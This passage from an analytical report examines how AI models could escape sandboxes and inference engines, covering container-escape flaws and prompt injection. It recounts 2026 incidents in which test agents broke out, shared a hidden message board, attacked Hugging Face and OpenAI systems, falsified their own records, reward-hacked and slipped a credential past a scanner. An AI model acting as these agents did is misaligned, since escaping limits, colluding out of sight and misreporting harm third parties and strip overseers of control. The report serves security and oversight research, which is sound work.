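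3. The model has enough influence over that data to trigger the flaw, even though other software may limit the length or form of its output.
4. The flaw gives control of the engine. Many flaws only let an attacker crash a server or slow it down, and a model whose engine has crashed isn't running at all.
5. The model can find the flaw and exploit it, perhaps without seeing the result of each attempt.
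6. The model actually tries, and nobody stops it in time.

An advisory may settle the fourth premise and help the operator check the first, but it usually leaves the other four open. Even if all six hold, the model has only gained control of a program and has not yet copied its weights off the company's machine.

The first four premises depend mainly on the flaw and the deployment, while the last two depend mainly on the model and its overseers. This makes a difference when there are many flaws. Let $q$ be the probability that the first four premises hold for any one flaw, and let $m$ be the probability that the last two hold. If the flaws are independent of one another and the model is equally able to exploit all of them, the probability of a takeover through at least one of $n$ flaws is

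$$P(\text{takeover}) = m\left[1-(1-q)^n\right]$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $q$ is 5 percent and $m$ is 10 percent. One flaw then gives a takeover probability of 0.5 percent, and fifty flaws give about 9 percent. The probability can't exceed 10 percent however many flaws there are, because the model still has to be able and inclined to use one, and to do so without being stopped.

Real flaws aren't independent, and nobody knows the values of $q$ and $m$. A more capable model would presumably raise $m$, and might also raise $q$ if it could exploit flaws that are harder to trigger. Still, the formula shows why one advisory is poor evidence that a model could take over its engine, while a steady stream of them is a good reason to design the system as if the model will eventually be able to exploit some flaw.

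The concern is worth taking seriously mainly because every deployment needs an engine. An operator can remove the browser, the Python tool and the internet connection, but not the software that loads the weights and processes the output. No other part of the serving stack has both such constant contact with the model and direct access to its weights. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* argues that engines are "a first-order security surface", although the paper mainly covers bugs that make a service unavailable or its answers wrong.

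However, an operator doesn't need every part of an engine. Turning tokens into text is much simpler than fetching images from the web or coordinating a dozen machines, and operators can turn off many of the features they don't use. Doing so leaves less faulty code for a model's output to reach, though probably still some.

No model is known to have attacked a serving engine, but the possibility is reason enough for a company with valuable private weights to isolate its engine. Tools are the more immediate problem, since OpenAI's agents reached the flaws they used in July by running code.

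## How well do containers, sandboxes and agent scaffolds hold?

When a model can run code, its sandbox is usually a more important barrier than its inference engine. The sandbox's strength depends largely on how much it shares with the machine it runs on. Ordinary containers share the most, and researchers have found a series of serious flaws in the software that sets them up, including NVIDIA's software for giving them access to GPUs. Virtual machines are generally stronger, but they start more slowly and are harder to combine with GPUs. In some recent failures, data left through a service that the sandbox had permission to use, without anything breaking out of the sandbox.

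### How the main kinds of isolation work

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the machine's memory, files and devices. To open a file or use the network, a program must send the kernel a request, called a system call.

In a container, the host's kernel gives a group of processes a restricted view of the machine and can refuse some of their system calls. The processes still call that kernel directly, so a flaw in it may let them escape. The developers of gVisor, an open-source alternative, describe a program isolated this way as "only one system call away from host compromise". An operator can reduce the danger by blocking the system calls a program doesn't need. This works for a program with a narrow job, but a coding agent may compile software, install packages and start a database, so its operator has to allow a large share of the kernel's system calls.

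gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. The substitute intercepts each system call and handles it with its own code. If a program asks for its process number, for instance, gVisor looks the number up in a private table and replies without involving the host. Other requests do need the host's help, but gVisor then makes its own system calls from a much shorter list and never passes the program's calls through. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor and the host's kernel, which share no code.

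A virtual machine runs its own kernel on emulated hardware. A program called a hypervisor manages the virtual machine and, with help from the processor, isolates it from the host. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor or an emulated device, such as the network card, to reach the host. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines called microVMs, provides only a few emulated devices, which leaves less code to attack.

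Developers disagree somewhat about which approach is safer. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes an agent sandbox built on Firecracker, calls a microVM the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. gVisor's introduction also calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", but its *Security Model* warns that virtualisation hardware doesn't make a system secure by itself, since an emulated device can be more complicated than a system call. Both projects have a product to promote, but the warning is fair. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. It failed to escape from a Firecracker one, but crashed the host while trying.

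### What isolation costs

| Isolation | Shared with the host | Cost in speed | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The whole kernel | Very little | Very little; most software runs unchanged |
| Intercepted system calls (gVisor) | The processor and a short list of system calls | Slower file and network operations | Some kernel features are missing |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, the hypervisor and imitation devices | Slower start and a fixed amount of memory | GPUs are hard to use, and the host's security tools can't see inside |

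Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* is the manual for a service that offers both of the stronger kinds of sandbox. It gives a start time of less than 200 milliseconds for gVisor and about one to two seconds for a microVM. Each microVM also uses a quarter of a processor core and 130 mebibytes of memory. An agent that ran 200 short commands, each in a fresh sandbox, would wait less than 40 seconds with gVisor and between three and seven minutes with microVMs. The difference hardly matters if the operator keeps one sandbox for the whole task. Other microVMs start faster, and *Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's start time in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

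Setting up a container or a microVM can take longer than a very small job itself. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of an agent running a piece of Python that finishes in 50 milliseconds. It proposes a lighter sandbox that starts in under 10 milliseconds but relies on the host's own kernel to enforce the limits.

Once a gVisor sandbox is running, how much it slows a program depends on what the program does. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, calculation and memory access run at full speed, while programs that make many small system calls slow down noticeably. Most of the guide's measurements come from an old mode that the developers no longer recommend, so they overstate the slowdown today. *Caging the Agents* (2026) has more useful figures from agents in a healthcare company. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40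 percent slower. The agents waited half a second to three seconds for each response from the model, so users would barely have noticed the slowdown.

Compatibility is probably a bigger obstacle to using sandboxes than speed. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of ordinary capabilities on five microVM sandboxes for coding agents. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The ranking is weak evidence because SideKernel's own developers ran the comparison and some of the other products had different purposes. The more important result is that none of the five passed every test, since developers whose tools keep failing inside a sandbox have a good reason to turn it off.

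The strongest isolation is hardest to get on machines with GPUs, which are the kind that hold model weights. Google's microVMs don't support GPUs. Docker's support is experimental and requires a GPU that nothing else is using, according to its *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough*. gVisor works with some GPU models, but Google Cloud warns that it doesn't protect against every flaw in NVIDIA's drivers. This matters for agents that do machine-learning research, but not for an agent that only edits a website, whose sandbox doesn't need a GPU.

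A virtual machine also hides what happens inside it. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that companies' security teams asked why their monitoring software couldn't see inside. The isolation that contained Claude also blocked that software. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

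Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its main products. In the claude.ai chatbot, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, uses the sandboxing features of the user's operating system, which start quickly but depend on the host's kernel. Anthropic chose a full virtual machine for Cowork because it didn't expect office workers to judge whether a command was safe.

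### Container escapes that affect AI machines

Most container systems, including Docker and Kubernetes, use a low-level tool called runc to create and run containers. A container that needs an NVIDIA GPU generally also needs the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, so the toolkit is common on machines that serve or train models. The table lists serious flaws in both tools since 2024.

| Software | Identifier | Class | Severity | Fixed in |
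|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | CVE-2024-0132 | Timing flaw, container escape | 9.0 | 1.16.2 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | CVE-2025-23359 | Timing flaw, container escape | 8.3 | 1.17.4 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | CVE-2025-23266 | Code execution with elevated permissions | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | CVE-2026-24260 | Timing flaw, code execution | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |
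| runc | CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881 | Container escape | High | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |

CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), a notice from the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, warned that CVE-2024-0132 could let "a rogue user or software" escape a container and take complete control of the host. The flaw was a delay between the toolkit checking something and using it, during which what had been checked could be changed.

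NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* lists CVE-2025-23359 as affecting every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.3, including the one that fixed the 2024 flaw. A news report reproduced in *AWS EKS Security Best Practices* describes the new flaw as a bypass for the earlier one. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gave another timing flaw a score of 8.5, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected. As with the inference engines, an operator who installed one fix could reasonably have thought the problem was solved.

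CVE-2025-23266 prompted the most urgent response. EGI SVG's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025), an advisory to a European federation of research computing centres, gave sites one week to patch the toolkit, remove it or apply a workaround. It also covered a less severe flaw, CVE-2025-23267, which has a severity score of 8.5. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* gives version 1.17.8 as the fix for both. The GCVE (2025) record for CVE-2025-23266 includes an assessment by the US agency CISA that lists no exploitation, but CISA made it within hours of the flaw's publication, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone exploited the flaw later.

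Flaws in the toolkit tend to be severe because a mistake in software with elevated privileges can expose the whole machine. NVIDIA says its GPU components for Kubernetes need those privileges to reach the host's files and devices, restart services and load parts of the kernel.

A maintainer, Sarai (2025), publicly announced the three runc flaws on 5 November 2025 in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*. Subscribers to a security mailing list had received the notice 20 days earlier. SecurityWeek reported that the flaws could lead to "full container breakouts", and AhnLab's *RUNC Security Update Advisory* lists the repaired versions. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, said in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) that it "does not consider containers a security boundary" and doesn't use them to separate its customers. Those customers might still have been using containers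 to separate their own workloads, so AWS told them to update.

Some of AWS's AI services were among the last to get the fix. SageMaker, which companies use to build and run models, included the patched version of runc in inference endpoints that customers created, restarted or updated on or after 25 November, 20 days after the announcement.

To use these flaws, an attacker generally needs some influence over how a container starts. AWS says that the runc flaws arise "when launching new containers". According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23359*, an attacker needs a specially made container image, the package of files from which a container starts. Red Hat rates that flaw "important" rather than critical because companies don't typically run images from attackers. A model that only runs commands inside a container somebody else has prepared doesn't choose the image, but a research agent with permission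 to start its own jobs might. The agent's operator therefore can't assume that every image comes from a trusted colleague.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether models could escape from containers that researchers had deliberately weakened with known kinds of flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in 56 percent of attempts, and the later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on every task. These results measure how well the models exploit such flaws, not how likely they are to escape from a patched and carefully configured container.

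### Text that gains the authority of a command

An agent scaffold decides which commands to run and where, so it can undermine a sandbox from outside. Anthropic received reports of several flaws in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026. In three of them, Claude Code processed parts of a project before the user had said whether to trust it, so a project from a stranger could run code on the user's machine. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing a project's settings. Anthropic's account doesn't include CVE identifiers or severity scores.

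These flaws didn't depend on the model's behaviour. Claude Code treated some of the contents of a settings file as commands, even though such a file looks like harmless data. Pickled files create the same danger in inference engines.

A language model receives the user's request, the pages it reads and the results from its tools as one sequence of tokens. The agent scaffold can label a web page as untrusted, but the label is just more text, which the model can ignore. If the page contains an instruction, the model may follow it and request a tool call. The scaffold then runs the tool with the user's permissions, even though a stranger wrote the instruction.

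Ordinary security checks miss much of the risk from an agent's tools. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every check for malicious software, then loads a project description containing hidden instructions into the model's input. The checks find nothing because the connector works correctly and the harmful part is plain English. A user can inspect a tool on their own computer and keep the same version, but the owner of a tool that runs on a remote server can change it at any time after the user has approved it.

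Developers have trained models to resist such instructions, with considerable success. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of these attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 gave in to about 0.1 percent of single attempts and to 5 or 6 percent of attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts. The risk is low for one person using the model for an afternoon, but higher for a company whose agents read thousands of documents a day.

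Asking a person to approve each action offers limited protection. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw. When Anthropic added a sandbox where Claude could work mostly without asking, requests fell by 84 percent.

A misaligned model can misbehave without any hidden instructions in the text it reads, so training it to ignore such instructions does little against this threat. A sandbox still helps because it limits what a command can reach, regardless of why the model issued it.

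### Why a sound sandbox can still fail

Few useful sandboxes are completely sealed. An agent may need to install packages, store files or query a database, and the services it uses for this normally run outside the sandbox. Google Cloud advises operators to protect each of these services, because an attacker can try to exploit them from inside the sandbox. It also warns that the drivers connecting a sandbox to storage may have privileged access to the host. gVisor's *Security Model* states, "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture." In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents left their test environment through a shared package service.

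Data can leave a sandbox through an approved service even if that service has no flaw. Claude Cowork could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. Outside researchers showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. Cowork checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. The data got out even though, in Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly". Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential.

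Approving an address therefore permits more than it appears to. A company that lets its agents reach a file-sharing site to download manuals has probably also let them upload files there.

An agent that can read credentials can get around a sandbox just as easily. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also asked for the employee's cloud credentials. Claude sent the credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Filters that look for instructions from strangers had little to detect because the user made the request. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. The exercise tested Claude's obedience, not its intentions, but a model with bad intentions would have had the same access to the credentials. Keeping them where Claude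 couldn't read them would have prevented the leak in either case.

The scope of a credential also limits the damage an agent can do. An agent with read-only access to a database can leak its contents but can't alter or delete them. Operators often grant more access than a task requires to avoid revisiting the permissions later, which makes any mistake more damaging.

Finally, an operator can misconfigure a good sandbox. On Google's service, code runs in a gVisor or microVM sandbox only if someone requests one, and unprotected code can run on the same machine. By default, Google's gVisor sandboxes can't reach the cluster's metadata, which includes information about the project and its machines, but its microVMs can unless the operator adds a network rule. Someone who switched from gVisor to a microVM for stronger isolation could lose that protection without noticing.

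Across Anthropic's products, the widely used hypervisors and system-call filters held, but the parts that Anthropic had built around them failed. This suggests that mistakes are most likely in a company's own connecting software, although the evidence is one company's record of the failures it knows about and chose to publish. The pattern makes sense because many skilled people have already attacked the standard components, while a company's own software may have had only a few weeks of internal review.

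For an AI developer, the most dangerous connection from a sandbox would be to the storage that holds the model's weights. If agents kept their working files in the same storage system, and their credentials gave access to both, a model could read the weights without escaping its sandbox.

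## What happened when AI models got out of their test environments?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face. Days later, agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a long account, and neither account describes any attempt to copy a model's weights. Other developers have since disclosed that their models entered real systems during tests. In some of those cases, the model did not have to break out of a sandbox because somebody had connected the test to the internet by mistake.

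### From a blocked task to a message board

The trouble began during training on 8 May, two months before the intrusion. An OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. OpenAI reports that after working on the problem for a long time, the agent tried to make an internal package service fetch the files. This service, a product called Artifactory, let agents install software without contacting the internet themselves. The attempt, a server-side request forgery, failed, but the agent left a file on the service.

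On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It left a note on the package service that read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had intended to keep these agents apart and had given each its own sandbox, but all the sandboxes could reach the package service. The agents also had the same credentials for the service, so they could leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw.

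By 26 May, agents had found a request-forgery flaw that did work. They sent requests to other sites through the package service, which had its own internet connection for downloading packages. Some agents also reached the internet through a web cache that OpenAI provided for controlled browsing. They found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to create pages on the site.

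A month later, agents used a different flaw, a faulty check on credentials, to become administrators of the package service. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a reported flaw into a working attack. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions designed it (Willison, 2026). OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the most its models could do. By 4 July, the agents were sending so much traffic that the package service stopped working.

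### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The rebuild erased the message board and closed the routes that staff knew about. But the agents still shared the service, which was still connected to the internet. Agents had regained internet access by the early hours of 8 July and built a new message board that day.

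The best figures on the new board come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never took part. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

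On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. When the second tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service, which had access that the agent lacked.

The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The credentials' owners had carelessly let them become public. On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets that exploited two zero-days, flaws with no existing fix, in how Hugging Face processed such files. One flaw exposed private files, and the other let the agents run commands.

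Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's workers, the machines that process datasets for the site. They gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several groups of machines. They moved this fast partly because the credentials they found on the workers gave access to much more than a worker needed for its job.

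The agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal told OpenAI that its own platform was not compromised. The agents got a place to store files by using leaked credentials belonging to a user of another company, which OpenAI doesn't name.

Hugging Face detected the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. TechCentral.ie reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its supply chain or with the tools that users share on the site.

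Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but the attack had already weakened. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including every important coordinator that METR identified. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended them. Nothing in either account suggests that OpenAI, which didn't yet know about the attack, stopped them to halt it.

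### The takeover inside OpenAI

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July, they took over the rebuilt package service by exploiting unsafe deserialization, a flaw that researchers keep finding in inference engines. This gave them a signing key they could use to create their own administrator credentials.

Agents had also replaced a trusted container image in the service's store with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement. Still, the episode shows that an agent doesn't need permission to choose a container's image if it can change the images in the store.

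The most serious access came on 19 July. Agents escaped from one of the package service's containers using a recently published Linux kernel flaw that OpenAI had not yet fixed on that machine. Agents also became administrators of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some were credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In a separate test that day, agents running on a different unreleased model found signing material left over from the earlier attack and used it to become administrators again.

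Much of this happened after OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. The agents had begun reading the secrets by 14:43, and they escaped from the container at 15:59. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

### Warnings and response

This was at least the fourth warning. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

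On 5 July, after the outage, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and took the service offline. But the people in charge didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests were running again two days later.

OpenAI's detection had therefore worked fairly well in June, but staff then wrongly let the suspicious behaviour continue. They may have done so because such behaviour is hard to interpret in a test that asks a model to hack something. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the earlier alerts as missed warnings, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

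After Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI at first contacted it only as a customer worried about its own data. The connection became clear on 20 July, when OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced because of the attack. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and they disabled 311 package repositories that had served as message boards. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and moved its research sandboxes into microVMs. On 23 July it reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July. For six days after its report, OpenAI had not known about all the copies on its own machines,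 which a company needs to know before it can tell whether a copy is running somewhere else.

### Would the usual safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. It makes three main claims, all based on checks it ran after the incident:

- Its current monitoring system, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.
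- With the instructions and agent scaffold of Codex, its commercial coding agent, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall to less than 1 percent of its earlier level.
- A second model that reviews risky actions in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested.

The first claim is believable, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had studied the incident and improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour, and it is much easier to catch an attack that has already happened. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who investigated the June alert let the test run even though they knew about the message board.

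The second claim comes from preliminary experiments. Even if it is right, it is less comforting than it sounds, because a single agent discovered the 14 credentials, and if 700 attackers became 7, the remaining agents could still share what they found. This illustration is rough, since the agents strongly influenced one another and a smaller group might never have formed a board.

The larger problem is that OpenAI had deliberately turned off these commercial safeguards in the research environment. Developers will want to keep measuring what their models can do without them, often using their newest models. METR thinks the filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not investigate this.

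### What the outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood had unusually good access. Their three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They also had a copy of the main message board. OpenAI didn't pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

They also had to push for enough data. OpenAI found that the roughly 285 transcripts available on the first two visits covered only about 30 percent of the agents' activity. The set they received on the third visit covered a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. From it, they also learned for the first time that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

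The investigation was much narrower than the incident. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out both the first message board and the takeover of OpenAI's cluster. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour, but not how far the agents had got into anyone's systems, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. OpenAI could also remove information that wasn't public. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from the removals it notes.

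The investigators couldn't run the research model, and no human could have read all the transcripts in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. This was awkward because agents running on the same model had joined the attack. METR caught several mistakes by GPT-5.6 Sol and thought it tended to accept the agents' own view of events. METR saw no sign of deliberate deception but couldn't rule it out.

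The two accounts agree on the outline but don't fully confirm each other, because METR took some technical details of the intrusion from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and OpenAI drew on METR's findings in its report. METR's evidence is strongest on what the agents wrote and why they joined. For the events of 19 July, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI, which worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings.

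The two accounts seem to conflict on one important point. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of its set, in which an agent had altered the record of its own actions. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Perhaps OpenAI is referring to a different set of logs, but it doesn't explain the difference. METR's account is more specific and includes an example of a false result in a transcript. All the cases METR found were small experiments, and it warns that more ambitious tampering might be undetectable.

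### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

The agents were mostly stuck on tasks that they couldn't solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. We can compare how likely an unsolved task and a solved one were to come up:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

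An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. Time may explain part of this difference, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A task that no model has solved isn't necessarily impossible, although ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

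To pass a task, an agent has to break into a program using a particular flaw and bring back a secret text, called a flag, as proof. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent the next several days looking for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

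In its first public statement, OpenAI said the attack was a search for "secret information that it could use to cheat the evaluation". METR's explanation is slightly different. It had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn about the scoring program or get access to it, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Both motives amount to trying to cheat on the test, and METR admits that they are hard to separate. It also had no time to check the classifications closely.

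OpenAI traces this behaviour partly to training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test, copied the original and received a reward for a correct answer. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the research model's training runs, and that rewards sometimes reinforced the habit. It also thinks the agents learned to leave each other messages because it had trained models to cooperate on shared tasks. No outsider has checked these findings, since METR's investigation didn't cover training.

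The agents' reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unauthorized. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began soon joined the attack. Among the few that held back, one decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this manipulating a real person. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

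### Did any agent go after the weights?

Neither report describes an agent that tried to find, open or copy a model's weights. OpenAI's report mentions weights only in describing how staff responded. They locked down the research model's weights, moved the saved versions into restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. METR's report doesn't mention weights.

This does not show that no agent tried. METR searched the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, including attacks on Hugging Face, deception of humans and tampering with records, but theft of weights wasn't among them. Its investigation also stopped at 13 July, six days before the agents gained their widest access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data, but makes no similar statement about weights.

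It is still unlikely that an agent stole the weights. Copying a model would not have helped anyone pass ExploitGym, and these agents wrote down their plans at great length. Of the files OpenAI reports them taking and gives a size for, the largest was 731 megabytes. The 405-billion-parameter model in vLLM's manual would take up about 1,100 times as much space. OpenAI also had good reason to look for such a theft, although it didn't publish a result.

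The most useful missing fact is whether any of the 956 secrets would have given access to stored weights. OpenAI mentions some of the secrets, such as keys for the package service, but doesn't say whether any would have. If so, the weights may have stayed safe only because the agents were looking for something else. Otherwise, the agents may have been far from being able to copy the weights, even with administrator access to a cluster.

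Neither report describes an attack on an inference engine. The flaws were in a package service, Hugging Face's data-processing software and the Linux kernel. The incident is strong evidence that agents with tools can find and exploit flaws in shared services, but it provides almost no evidence about attacks on an engine through a model's output alone.

It is debatable whether this was a rogue deployment. OpenAI had launched the agents that the two reports describe, and neither report mentions unauthorised copies of a model. But for days, OpenAI didn't know what hundreds of those agents were doing.

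### Broken barriers and open doors

The Hugging Face case was the largest of several in 2026, and they involved different failures.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that clearly broke out of its sandbox while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the contest's rules asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on submitting publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

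On another task, the same model got a login credential past a scanner meant to block it, and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI suspended access to the model, added a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it discovered that its agents might be behind the attack on Hugging Face.

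In November, OpenAI disclosed another case. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an internal model tried to reach the internet after the approved connection from its sandbox stopped working. A second model tried to trick AI graders with fake notes. As in May, a model looked for a way around an obstacle that may have been a simple malfunction. Trying to reach the internet is less serious than successfully escaping, but it shows much the same tendency.

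Two other cases took place at outside organisations that test models. OpenAI (2026) explains that Irregular, a security company, told OpenAI's models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the test connected. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one, apparently through a basic flaw, without having to escape from a sandbox first.

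The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet. The institute identified 19 events in which agents went too far. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved another company's models. In one event, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub credential that the other company's agent had left in public view. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

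Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Claude models, whose instructions described a simulation, broke into real outside systems after a misconfiguration connected their tests to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it judged the models' behaviour misaligned despite the faulty setup, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

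Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. That alone doesn't mean a model broke out of its sandbox, since a model can also reach real systems when a test is connected to them by mistake.

| Case | Internet access in the test | Did a model defeat its sandbox or network limits? |
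|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Blocked or restricted | Yes, repeatedly |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Blocked | Yes |
| OpenAI's November disclosure | Through an approved connection that failed | It tried; success is not established |
| UK AI Security Institute | Allowed on purpose | No; agents went beyond the permitted targets |
| Irregular | Open by mistake | No |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Open by mistake | No; the tests were already connected |

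The first two cases matter most for self-exfiltration, because a model trying to copy its weights would presumably also have to get past barriers. The wrongly connected tests show less about a model's ability to escape than about how often testers make mistakes and how readily models act on the assumption that nothing is real. They still matter because a similar mistake could expose stored weights.

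We can't use this list to calculate how often models escape. Developers and testers chose what to disclose, and some cases became known only because a company checked its old records after the Hugging Face incident or because an outside victim noticed. Nobody has published the number of comparable tests in which nothing went wrong.

### Were the models only doing their tasks?

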